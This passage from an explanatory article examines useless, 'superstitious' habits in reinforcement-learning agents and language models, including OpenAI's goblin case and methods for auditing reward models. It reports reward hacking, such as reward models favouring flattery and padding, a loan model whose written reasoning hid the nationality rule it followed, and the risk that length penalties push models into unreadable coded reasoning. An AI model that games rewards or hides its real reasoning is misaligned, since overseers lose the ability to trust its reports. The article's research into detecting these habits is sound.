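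Software tasks allow a more direct method, because a program can return to an earlier point and try again. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) has a language model finish a solution several times from the start and end of each reasoning step, and credits the step with the change in the success rate. It outperformed standard PPO on maths problems. If the arm succeeded in 36 of 40 attempts from just before the shake and 36 of 40 from just after it, this method would give the shake zero credit, whereas the labelling method described earlier would give it 0.9. With 40 attempts at each point, though, noise would typically put the estimated difference off by about 0.07.

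### Asking whether the reward would have come anyway

Counterfactual credit assignment tries to measure how much an action contributed to a reward compared with what the agent might have done instead. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) does this by looking back from an outcome and estimating how likely each earlier action was, given that outcome. A later version, by Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), weights each action by

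w = P(a | s, reward) / π(a | s) − 1

Suppose the arm shakes before 66 per cent of all grasps and before 66 per cent of successful ones. The ratio is 1, so w is 0 and the shake gets no credit. If the arm closes its gripper in half of its attempts but in all of its successful ones, closing the gripper gets a weight of 1. The weight measures contingency. With exact weights, the average update is the same as in REINFORCE, but the policy no longer drifts in response to rewards that an action did not help produce.

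The result depends on whether the 2019 method looks back from the state the agent reached or from the reward. If a shake leaves the wrist at a slightly different angle, the state reveals whether the arm shook. The probability of a shake given the state then becomes 1 or 0, and the weight after a shake becomes 0.52. Meulemans and colleagues showed that when later states reveal earlier actions in this way, the method becomes as noisy as REINFORCE. Looking back from the reward avoids this problem because success contains no information about the wrist. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes a related approach, which subtracts a baseline that uses information about later events, such as luck outside the agent's control, but excludes anything that reveals which action the agent chose.

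The agent still has to estimate these probabilities from its own experience. If its first three successes all followed a shake, a simple count estimates the probability of a shake given success as 1. With a policy that shakes half the time, the weight is then 1, the same credit REINFORCE would give. More data corrects this if the arm is still trying the alternative. More data won't help if a learned reward function rewards the shake, because the shake then does contribute to the reward. And if the arm copied its shake from a demonstrator, exact weights would give the shake no positive or negative credit, so the arm would keep shaking as often as before.

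## Whether useless behaviour fades with further training

A robot arm might lose a habit of shaking its wrist if training went on long enough, even if the shaking didn't affect its reward. One view is that optimisation removes waste, so an agent that keeps improving should eventually drop any behaviour that doesn't help it. The opposing view is that training removes only behaviour that lowers reward. A habit that doesn't lower reward gets no corrective signal, so it stays until something changes its effect on reward.

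Some evidence from language models supports the view that useless behaviour fades with further training. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that the amount of reasoning a model writes grows, peaks and then shrinks as the model trains on a task. But this decline doesn't show that all the remaining reasoning is useful.

### What a small cost does

The two-action policy from earlier shows how much depends on cost. Suppose the arm's grasp succeeds whether it shakes or holds still, a shake lasts five steps, and each of those steps costs c. A shake then earns 1 − 5c and holding still earns 1, so the expected change in θ per episode is

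−η p(1 − p) × 5c

If c is zero, the policy only drifts, however long training continues. If c is above zero, θ falls on average and shaking eventually becomes rare.

The shaking can take a long time to fade, because the algorithm gets evidence that holding still is better only when the arm holds still. The table shows approximately how many episodes pass before the arm shakes only half the time, with a step size of 0.05 and a baseline that keeps chance drift small.

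| Cost per step of shaking | Starting at 90% shaking | Starting at 99% | Starting at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never, on average | never, on average | never, on average |
| 0.001 | 53,000 | 433,000 | 4,100,000 |
| 0.01 | 5,300 | 43,000 | 405,000 |
| 0.1 | 530 | 4,300 | 41,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a five-step shake reduces the return by about 5 per cent, which corresponds to the row for 0.01. The shake may therefore be fading but still present when the engineers stop training, so both views can be right about the same arm.

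How fast the habit fades also depends on the algorithm. Under natural policy gradient, θ falls at the same average rate however common the habit is. An arm that starts at 99 per cent would need about 1,800 episodes instead of 43,000, provided it sometimes holds still.

GRPO can magnify a tiny drop in reward, as in the example of the padded solutions, but only if a group contains attempts both with and without the habit. If the arm shakes in 99 of every 100 attempts, it shakes in every attempt in about 92 per cent of groups of eight, and those groups produce no update. If some attempts in a group fail, the difference in reward between success and failure is much larger than the drop caused by the habit.

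The penalty for the habit also has to exceed the extra reward that the reward model gives it. If a reward model overrates each step of the shake by 0.02, a penalty of 0.01 per step still leaves a net bonus of 0.01, and the shaking increases.

### Reasoning that has outlived its use

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the second view to language models. Its author had expected reinforcement learning to make a model's reasoning as efficient as possible, but came to doubt this. Training also strengthens reasoning that only accompanied a right answer, like the arm's shake before a grasp. Later, the model may learn to reach the answer without writing anything down first. The written reasoning then no longer affects the reward, so training puts no pressure on the model to drop it. The post compares this leftover reasoning to a vestigial organ.

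The post's test used a model from an earlier experiment, *Do models say what they learn?* The experimenters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct short descriptions of people applying for a $5,000 loan, including their age, job, income and nationality. The model wrote its reasoning and then recommended approval or rejection. The reward followed a hidden rule to approve every Canadian and reject every American. After training, the model's recommendations matched the rule on 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new applications, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor.

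For the post, one of those experimenters then made the trained model answer without reasoning. Agreement with the rule fell to 73.6 per cent with the original instructions to reason, and to 81.3 per cent with instructions to give only a recommendation. The post concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the model being in an unfamiliar situation.

Half the applicants are Canadian, so guessing would give 50 per cent, which makes these figures less impressive. Of the 49.5 points the model had gained over guessing, it kept about 24 in one condition and 31 in the other. It can apply the rule without reasoning, but much less reliably.

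The original experiment also contains evidence against the post's conclusion. The experimenters took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning, and had the model make a new recommendation. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the written reasoning, even when this meant breaking the rule it had learned. Nationality had slanted that reasoning. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model's reasoning described a $1,090 shortfall as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American.

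The loan decision depends on a single word in the application, so it doesn't require reasoning, but this model relied on its reasoning when it produced any. Similarly, the arm's task doesn't require a shake, but the arm can close its gripper only from the position a shake leaves it in. A little further training on immediate answers would show whether the model's agreement dropped by 18 to 26 points only because it was unfamiliar with answering that way. If so, agreement should quickly return to nearly 100 per cent.

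The experiment is also a weaker test of persistence than it seems, because dropping the reasoning might have reduced the model's reward. The model could receive up to 0.5 for putting its reasoning and recommendation in the required format, compared with up to 2 for a correct recommendation. The training also penalised it for moving away from its original behaviour. Both encouraged the model to keep writing something, whether or not the text was useful.

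Another result from the same experiment supports the post's account of how such reasoning arises. The experimenters trained further models on rules about other attributes, such as age or income. The models usually came to cite an attribute more often if citing it had tended to go with right answers before training, and less often if it had tended to go with wrong ones. These shifts were modest, and the experimenters call this part of their work preliminary.

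### Text that looks useless

Reasoning can also look useless and still contribute to the answer. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and found that some, including DeepSeek's R1, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Cutting the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility reduced accuracy by 53 per cent, which suggests that the illegible text helped the models reach their answers.

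The cut may have done harm in other ways, though. It removes whatever would have come after the threshold and makes the model answer from an unfinished argument, which it may rarely have done in training. Cutting the same amount of legible reasoning from similar problems would be a useful control. The illegible text was also more common on harder questions, perhaps because it helps the model answer them or because long reasoning has more time to deteriorate. Jose lists vestigial tokens as one of several possible explanations.

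*State over Tokens* (2025) gives a reason why odd text might be useful to a language model. The model produces one token at a time and carries its working forward in the text, so the tokens could store intermediate results in a form that has little to do with what the words mean to a reader.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested how much the meaning of a trace matters by training small models from scratch to solve mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct route. The trace recorded, step by step, the squares that A*, a standard search algorithm, had examined. In a second version of the data, they swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze came with a record of a search through a different one.

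On one type of maze, models trained on the correct traces found a valid route 79.9 per cent of the time, and models trained on swapped traces did so 83.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on routes alone did so only 10.0 per cent of the time. Writing a trace therefore helped a great deal, even if it described the wrong maze. As the researchers increased the share of swapped traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered, which they think suggests that consistency matters more than correctness.

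They then continued training with GRPO. The table gives results before and after 140 training steps, with each model tested on the type of maze it had learned from. A trace is valid if it records a correct A* search of the maze the model was given. The figures for valid traces cover only the mazes that the model solved.

| Mazes and traces in the original training | Mazes solved | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
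| Without loops, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Cave-like, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Cave-like, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

Further training made all four models better at solving mazes, but it never corrected the irrelevant traces, and in one model it made about half of the valid ones invalid. This fits the view that training doesn't change behaviour that doesn't affect the reward. The models had learned the irrelevant content from the examples they first imitated, and nothing later removed it.

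The study doesn't show that a model trained to write a trace could do without it, because the model that solved 10.0 per cent of mazes had never learned to write one. The loan test, by contrast, stopped a model that was used to reasoning from writing its reasoning out. In both experiments, the text's apparent meaning is a poor guide to whether the text helps.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full history of a useless habit in models that millions of people were using. It reports that OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors with GPT-5.1. When staff checked in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since that model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The rise linked the habit to the new model but didn't show what had caused it.

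After GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The "Nerdy" personality was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. It produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as an average response elsewhere. OpenAI argues that a habit picked up from a general internet fashion would have been spread more evenly. Two of the explanations for useless habits still fit this pattern. The instructions could have brought out whimsy the model had already picked up, or training could have rewarded mentions of the creatures.

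OpenAI compared responses to the same task from its reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with these words higher. If these words had made no difference to the reward, the figure should have been around half, so this is strong evidence that the reward encouraged the habit of using them.

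The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the word "goblin", since responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same response again would separate the word's effect from that of the other playfulness. OpenAI also doesn't explain how the reward worked, though a model presumably scored the responses for nerdy playfulness. Within the Nerdy personality, a creature metaphor was arguably close to what the designers had asked for.

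The habit is easier to call superstitious in ordinary responses, which were written without the Nerdy instructions and didn't receive the Nerdy reward. As creature words became more common in training samples with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. The same network produces both kinds of response, so strengthening a phrase in one can strengthen it in the other. If no other reward favoured goblins, mentioning them brought no reward in ordinary responses, and nothing seems to have discouraged it either. This is close to superstition in the strict sense, although the habit began with a reward elsewhere.

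OpenAI also describes a loop that can carry a habit from one model to the next. Developers often train a later model to imitate an earlier model's responses, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. If the reward favours responses that mention goblins, more of those responses end up in the fine-tuning data, and the later model mentions goblins before its own reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with overused references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

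Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Retiring the personality also removed the instructions that brought those words out, so the drop doesn't show that the model had lost the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes similar evidence from Arena, a model-testing website, where the creature words appeared in traffic that had no instruction to suppress them.

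The habit's return in GPT-5.5 supports the idea that habits persist through reused data, but the old reward may also have contributed, because OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. OpenAI has since removed that reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words. Only a model trained entirely after those changes could show whether they work, and OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5.

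OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to keep GPT-5.5 from mentioning creatures. An instruction like this is quick to add but doesn't remove the underlying tendency. OpenAI also published a command that lets users start Codex without the instruction.

### Withholding the reward

A more direct way to remove a habit is to withhold reward whenever it appears, as Timberlake and Lucas did with pigeons that approached the hopper. The arm would earn 1 for a successful grasp only if it didn't shake first, and otherwise nothing. An arm that shakes before 99 per cent of grasps would shake before only half of them after about 2,200 episodes, compared with 43,000 with a penalty of 0.01 per step.

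The drawback is that 99 in 100 successful grasps earn nothing at first, so until the habit fades the arm learns little about how to grasp and may get worse at it. The method also needs a reliable detector, which Cheng and colleagues lacked when they withheld reward from repetitive answers.

### Charging for length or effort

A small penalty on every step needs no detector, so it also applies to useless habits that nobody has noticed. In the discussion below *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, one commenter argues that a length penalty would remove most vestigial reasoning, at least when the reward depends only on results and the model faces familiar problems. The post's author agrees that it probably would, and expects the loan model to end up writing no reasoning at all. The two views are therefore closer than they first seem, because both sides expect a penalized habit to fade.

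The per-token penalty can also remove useful work. Suppose checking an answer takes 200 tokens and raises the model's chance of being right from 80 to 90 per cent. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.001 per token, the check adds 0.1 to the expected reward but incurs a penalty of 0.2, so training discourages it. At 0.0001 per token, the check is worth keeping, but 200 tokens of padding reduce the reward by only 0.02 and may take a long time to disappear.

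The post's author advises against length penalties for another reason. They reward a model for fitting more reasoning into fewer tokens, which could encourage it to write in a code that people can't read. The author also suggests that vestigial reasoning has some value to people who monitor models, because it may preserve traces of what the model once considered.

It is also hard to tell what a length penalty has achieved. Researchers usually compare models' final accuracy with the length of their reasoning. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026) points out that this comparison can't show whether a model makes more progress with the same amount of reasoning or merely stops sooner. A model that stops sooner may still pad its reasoning at the same rate as before.

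### Phasing out the bonus

If a shaping reward encourages the habit, designers can reduce that reward to zero during training. In animals, stopping a reward usually makes the behaviour decline, although Skinner's hopping pigeon made more than 10,000 unrewarded responses before it stopped. A simple policy-gradient agent doesn't reliably lose a habit this way. If a robot arm loses only its bonus for shaking, its policy goes back to drifting. If it loses every reward, each REINFORCE update is zero and the policy stops changing.

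Removing the bonus is therefore most useful before the habit is well established, and when combined with a small penalty. But removing it too early takes away the help it was meant to give, as may have happened to the agents trained with PIES on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering out examples of a habit keeps a new model from learning it by imitation. But someone has to decide what to filter, and a list of words can be both too broad and too narrow. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so filtering out frogs would mainly have removed good examples. A filter for only goblins and gremlins would have missed the raccoons and ogres.

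A tendency can also move to words that the filter allows. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) told small language models that they loved a particular animal or felt a particular emotion, and had them continue lists of numbers or symbols. The instruction slightly changed which characters the models wrote. When the researchers banned the character that had become most overused and ran the models again, a new overused character appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and type of list, but in none of the 24 comparison runs with neutral instructions.

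When the researchers imposed a stricter ban, on all digits, a model told to love snails wrote "snail" in its list of numbers. When they banned that word, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote fragments such as "snill" and "snoo".

Even so, the widest ban tested cut the amount of the trait that passed to a student model to about a quarter, although it left the character frequencies of two models 81 per cent as different as before. Results also depended on how the model had acquired the trait. When the researchers instilled it by fine-tuning rather than by an instruction, the main effect was to make the first fragment of the animal's name more likely, and banning that fragment stopped the trait from passing to the student. The variety of creatures in OpenAI's data suggests a broader tendency than a preference for one word, which would make it harder to filter.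 But the researchers applied their bans while the models were writing, whereas OpenAI filtered finished text.

Filtering text does not fix a faulty reward. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write lists of numbers or invented words, and trained them with scores from a judge model that they had made to prefer a certain animal. The student never saw any text from the judge, but its preference still shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 48 combinations tested. The shifts were small, roughly a 7 per cent change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and in many combinations the researchers detected none. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourite animals.

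## How to detect superstitious behaviour and find its cause

OpenAI could trace its models' use of the word "goblin" to a reward partly because the word is easy to count. Wrist shaking isn't labelled in a robot's logs, so engineers first have to notice the habit and define it precisely enough for software to detect. Animal researchers have had trouble with this step. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, some studies of rats and pigeons defined responses poorly, or treated the absence of one response as evidence about superstition in general, although the animals may have been doing something that nobody measured. Engineers can guard against this by recording many of an agent's movements or phrases before choosing which ones to test.

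### Whether the behaviour affects either reward

The suppression test, such as locking the arm's wrist, is more reliable if the behaviour is suppressed at random. Each time the arm is about to shake, software has a 50% chance of replacing those five steps with a default action, such as holding still. The grasps with and without the shake should then have similar cups, lighting and motor temperatures.

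Suppose engineers test three habits of one arm in this way, keeping each habit in 1,000 grasps and replacing it in another 1,000. The true return is the share of cups that the arm puts in a box, and the learned return is the total score from the reward model. The numbers are invented.

| Habit | True return, habit kept | True return, habit replaced | Learned return, habit kept | Learned return, habit replaced | Conclusion |
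|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging the cup upright | 0.90 | 0.71 | 41.0 | 33.5 | Useful |
| Turning the cup towards the camera | 0.90 | 0.90 | 41.0 | 36.2 | Superstitious in the broad sense |
| Shaking the wrist | 0.90 | 0.89 | 41.0 | 41.1 | Superstitious in the strict sense |

The shake seems to add one percentage point to the true return, but with 1,000 grasps in each group the margin of error is about 2.6 points. The test therefore rules out a large effect but not a small one. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 7,000 grasps in each group.

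Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, automated the search for moments when an agent's choice makes no difference. They trained a second network, the mask, which looks at each state and either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. Training minimises

| η(masked agent) − η(original agent) |

where η is the expected total reward. The mask also has to replace at least a set share of the actions, because otherwise it could reach a difference of zero by never intervening. In the game Pong, for example, the agent's paddle movements hardly matter while the ball is flying towards the opponent, so the mask can randomise them.

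Across ten games, masking changed the agents' total reward by 5.17 per cent on average and by 14.98 per cent at most. By contrast, attacking the agent at the tenth of steps that the mask rated most important cut its winning rate in Pong by 84.9 percentage points. Attacking steps chosen using the agent's own value estimates cut it by only 0.4 points, so the mask was much better at finding the steps that mattered.

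A step is a candidate for superstition if the mask rates it as unimportant but the agent does the same thing there nearly every time. A paddle that jitters at random while the ball is away doesn't qualify, because the jitter shows only that training gave the agent no incentive to control the paddle then. Engineers could distinguish superstition in the strict sense from superstition in the broad sense by training one mask on the true reward and another on the learned reward.

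Random replacement can also make a useless habit look important. If the gripper is just above the cup, a random motor command may knock the cup over, whereas holding still would do no harm. For robots, a sensible default action is therefore a better replacement than a random one.

*RICE* (2024) simplifies the method by training the mask with ordinary PPO and giving it a bonus for each step it masks. Masking a step is worthwhile only if it loses less reward than the bonus adds, so the bonus in effect sets the size below which a loss is treated as negligible.

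### Whether it causes reward or only accompanies it

Ordinary logs can help identify which habits to test, but a contingency calculated from them (the success rate with the behaviour minus the rate without it) can mislead. Suppose the logs of 1,000 grasps, recorded without intervention, show the following successes.

| Position of the cup | Arm shook | Arm held still |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
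| On its side | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| All cups | 410 of 500 (82%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |

Over all cups the contingency is 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24, so shaking seems to raise the chance of success by 24 percentage points. But the contingency is zero for upright cups and for cups on their sides when each group is measured separately. The arm mostly shakes before upright cups, which are easier to grip, so the cup's position is a common cause of both the shaking and the success. Conversely, if the arm shook mainly before difficult grasps, a shake that helped might seem useless.

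Analysing each position separately solves the problem only if someone recorded the position. Randomising whether the arm shakes works even without that record. If a coin flip determines whether the arm shakes, shaking is equally common before both kinds of cup. The arm then succeeds 70 per cent of the time with or without a shake, and the measured contingency is zero apart from chance variation.

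Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, apply similar reasoning to single episodes. They give the example of two people who choose lottery numbers, one of whom wins. The winner's choice led to the prize, but both choices had the same expected value, so the difference between the two people was luck. Pan and Schölkopf treat the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second player, called nature. The return of any episode is then

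G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ (Aₜ + γBₜ)

where V(s₀) is the average return from the starting state. Aₜ, the advantage, is how much better the agent's action was than its average action in that state, and Bₜ is how much better nature's move was than average.

Suppose the arm has a 0.70 chance of success at the start and γ is 1. It shakes, which doesn't change that chance, so A is 0. The moving tray then happens to stop with the cup upright, raising the chance to 0.90 (B = 0.20). The arm chooses a firmer grip than usual, which raises it to 0.95 (A = 0.05), and the cup doesn't slip (B = 0.05). The initial 0.70 and these changes add up to the return of 1. REINFORCE would credit the shake with the whole return, but here it gets no credit.

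The advantage compares an action with the policy's own average. If the arm always shakes, shaking is its average action and has an advantage of zero, even if the task requires it. The comparison needs data in which the arm sometimes holds still. Pan and Schölkopf's method can take such data from a different policy, and their proof that the decomposition is unique assumes that the data cover every possible transition. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the method can use another policy's data without importance sampling, a correction that can make estimates extremely noisy.

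Pan and Schölkopf tested the method on five simplified Atari games. In the games with random events, agents did best when the method estimated both skill and luck, and worst when it estimated neither. In the games without random events, estimating luck made no difference, as expected. These experiments measured how well the agents learned to play, but didn't test whether the method would pick out a useless habit. In random environments, the method also needs a learned model of how likely different random events are.

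### Where it came from

Once engineers know that a habit is useless, they can compare what the three explanations predict. The predictions in the table are for cases where only one explanation applies and training starts from a policy that varies its actions.

| Test | Coincidence | Prior repertoire | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat training with the same start and the same reward model | Habits differ between runs | Same habit in most runs | Same habit in most runs |
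| Examine the policy before training | Habit no more common than its alternatives | Habit already common | Habit may be rare |
| Train on the true reward instead | Habits still differ between runs | Same habit in most runs | No tendency towards this habit |
| Train on random rewards | Habits differ between runs | Same habit in many runs | No tendency towards this habit |
| Withhold all reward after the habit, from the start of training | Habit doesn't form | Habit present at first, then fades | Habit doesn't form |
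| Score matched episodes with and without the habit | Same score | Same score | Higher score with the habit |

Even a few repeated runs can make coincidence unlikely. If the agent is equally likely to end up shaking or still in each run, the chance that it ends up shaking in all ten runs is about 1 in 1,000. Telling whether the behaviour comes from the agent's prior repertoire or from a faulty reward also requires changing the reward.

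A habit that appears in one in a thousand of the starting policy's attempts has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 100, but a reward that favours it could still make it common. A model's current behaviour also only partly shows what it is ready to learn. Mao and colleagues found two saved copies of OLMo-2 that both solved 3.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one copy solved 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other solved 55 per cent.

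A crossed experiment can test the effects of prior repertoire and the learned reward, both separately and in combination. Engineers would first train some arms to imitate recordings of a person with an unsteady hand and others to imitate a steadier person, then train half of each group on the learned reward and half on the true reward. If the shake appears only in arms that imitated the unsteady person, whichever reward they were trained on, it came from imitation. If it appears only in arms trained on the learned reward, whichever person they imitated, the learned reward caused it. If it becomes common only in arms with both conditions, the case resembles that of the robot that opened the wrong drawer, where the reward amplified a mistake the robot already made.

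Swapping one reward model for another is less informative than using the true reward, because the two models may share a fault. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open-weight reward models and found that they inherit differences in values from their pretrained models. Two reward models built from the same pretrained model could therefore favour the same habit, even if they were trained on different human judgements. If the policy also came from that pretrained model, the habit might be both in its prior repertoire and favoured by its reward.

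Engineers can mostly learn what the omission test shows about an agent with less work, by looking at the starting policy. The test is more useful when a habit doesn't fade, which means that either the agent almost never tries the alternative or something besides the withheld reward is maintaining the habit. That could be a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, or a reward for the same habit in another setting, as with the goblins that spread to ordinary ChatGPT responses.

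### Scoring matched pairs

The most direct evidence about a learned reward comes from comparing pairs of episodes that differ only in the habit. A simulator can replay the same grasp with and without the shake, and the reward model can score both. For a chatbot, a second language model can rewrite an answer to add or remove a feature.

Comparing the average scores of unmatched answers would repeat the mistake with the upright cups. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a dataset in which very negative texts also contain more typos. A reward model that dislikes typos and ignores sentiment would still give positive texts a higher average score. They instead define the effect of a feature as the average of

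R(answer with the feature) − R(same answer without it)

Rewriting can also introduce an error. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos while making the requested change. Suppose an answer with typos and a needless compliment scores 5.0, where the compliment adds 0.4 and correcting the typos would add 1.0. Removing the compliment by rewriting gives a score of 5.0 − 0.4 + 1.0 = 5.6, so the compliment seems to lower the score by 0.6. They correct for this by rewriting the answer again to put the compliment back. This version scores 6.0, and comparing it with 5.6 gives the correct effect of 0.4, because the typos are corrected in both versions.

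The correction works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions and if those changes add to the score independently of the feature. Reber and colleagues also warn that removing a feature from answers that have it can have a very different effect from adding it to answers that don't. Removal tests whether the reward helps sustain an existing habit, while addition tests whether it would encourage an agent to adopt the habit.

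### Searching for biases that nobody suspected

Matched pairs can test for a bias only once someone has thought of it. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to read sampled answers with their scores and propose features that might raise the score. The researchers tested each proposal on matched pairs, kept the most promising ones, had the language model suggest variations, and repeated the process. They counted a feature as a bias if the reward model preferred answers with it and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred answers without it.

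They searched Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model in a standard ranking of reward models, using questions on 20 topics. The search produced 17 candidates, 10 of which held up on new questions for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by accident, after one sampled answer contained a typo. The language model proposed typos as a feature, then doubled words, then extra spacing. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with typos or doubled words but higher scores to answers with extra spaces.

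Triple spacing closely resembles the arm's shake because it doesn't change the answer's content. Some of the other nine biases are more debatable, such as suggesting that a person distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, which many people would consider reasonable advice.

The reward model's biases also depended on the type of request. Formatting an answer as a list raised its score by 2.30 on average when users asked how to do an everyday task, but by only 0.02 across a broad mixture of requests. An audit that averages over all requests could therefore miss a bias strong enough to create a habit in one kind of answer.

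He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each explanation twice, by adding the feature it named to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. On one reward model, 48 per cent of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 36 per cent of GPT-4o's. The explanations that failed presumably sounded plausible too, which is a good reason to test such explanations before accepting them.

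Using just 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences in another reward model, including preferences for padding, restating the user's details and adding precise margins of uncertainty. They then retrained the model on examples in which the worse answer had one of these features. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised the score to 76.2, so most of the gain came from extra training and about 2.5 points came from knowing the biases.

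Both searches examined only a few reward models, but others have the problem too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, and discovered new ones related to the order of answers and the styles of particular models. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use a reward model to search for its own failures, which also doesn't require a list of suspected features.

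One can also audit the preference data before training a reward model on them. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for simple features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. In RewardBench2, a set of human preferences, it found known patterns, such as the importance of length, without being told to look for them. In one of the six parts of the data, none of 95 candidate features was significant. The method could not determine whether that part had no superficial patterns or had some that its features could not express.

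A bias in a reward model doesn't always become a habit because, as Wang and colleagues note, a policy may never write the kind of text that the bias favours. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to study this by adding a known bias to the reward and watching for the matching habit. Models took longer to find a shortcut that was less closely associated with the task at the start. Once a formatting shortcut appeared in 20 per cent of answers, it took about 140 more training steps to reach 30 per cent, whether the added bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

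That result is surprising, because in the two-action example a habit grows in proportion to its bonus. According to the paper, the speed depends mainly on how hard the shortcut is for the model to produce. Rescaling rewards, as GRPO does, could also make the speed depend less on the size of the bonus. Either way, the size of a bias in an audit is a poor guide to how fast the habit will spread. Planting a bias also checks the tests themselves, since a method that can't find a bonus the engineers added is unlikely to find one they don't know about.

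### Saliency maps and reward distances

A saliency map shows which inputs a learned reward depends on. It gives the gradient for each input, meaning how much the reward changes when that input changes slightly. An input's effect on the reward also depends on how much the input varies. Suppose the arm's learned reward rises by 2.0 per metre of gripper height and by only 0.05 per unit of wrist speed. If the height varies by 0.3 metres in an episode, it can change the reward by 0.6. If the wrist speed varies by 40 units, it can change the reward by 2.0, despite its much smaller gradient. Tien and colleagues used both the gradients and the variation in the inputs to explain their spinning arm's high learned reward.

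A gradient describes the effect of small changes around a particular state, so a saliency map made from normal grasps may be misleading about a very fast shake. The map also can't show whether the policy will exploit the input. It is therefore more useful for choosing which matched pairs to make than as a substitute for them.

Reward distances compare a whole learned reward with the true one, in tasks where the true reward is available. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the best-known measure, EPIC, which doesn't require training a policy. It first converts both rewards to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between them over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance:

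distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards are equivalent and 1 if they are opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it also leaves the distance unchanged (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025). In the 2020 experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well policies trained on it would perform, even in new environments.

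EPIC is less suitable for finding a single habit. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 over the sampled steps, and the learned reward is identical except for a bonus of 0.5 on the 5 per cent of steps in which the arm shakes. If the shaking is unrelated to the true reward, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.994 and the EPIC distance is only about 0.05, even though an arm that shakes for 50 steps would collect an extra 25 points.

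There are also technical objections to EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that its first stage evaluates learned rewards outside the situations they were trained on, where their scores are inaccurate. EPIC limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the learned one, but *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of this type is "sound". This means a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns possible in the task.

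### What the tests can miss

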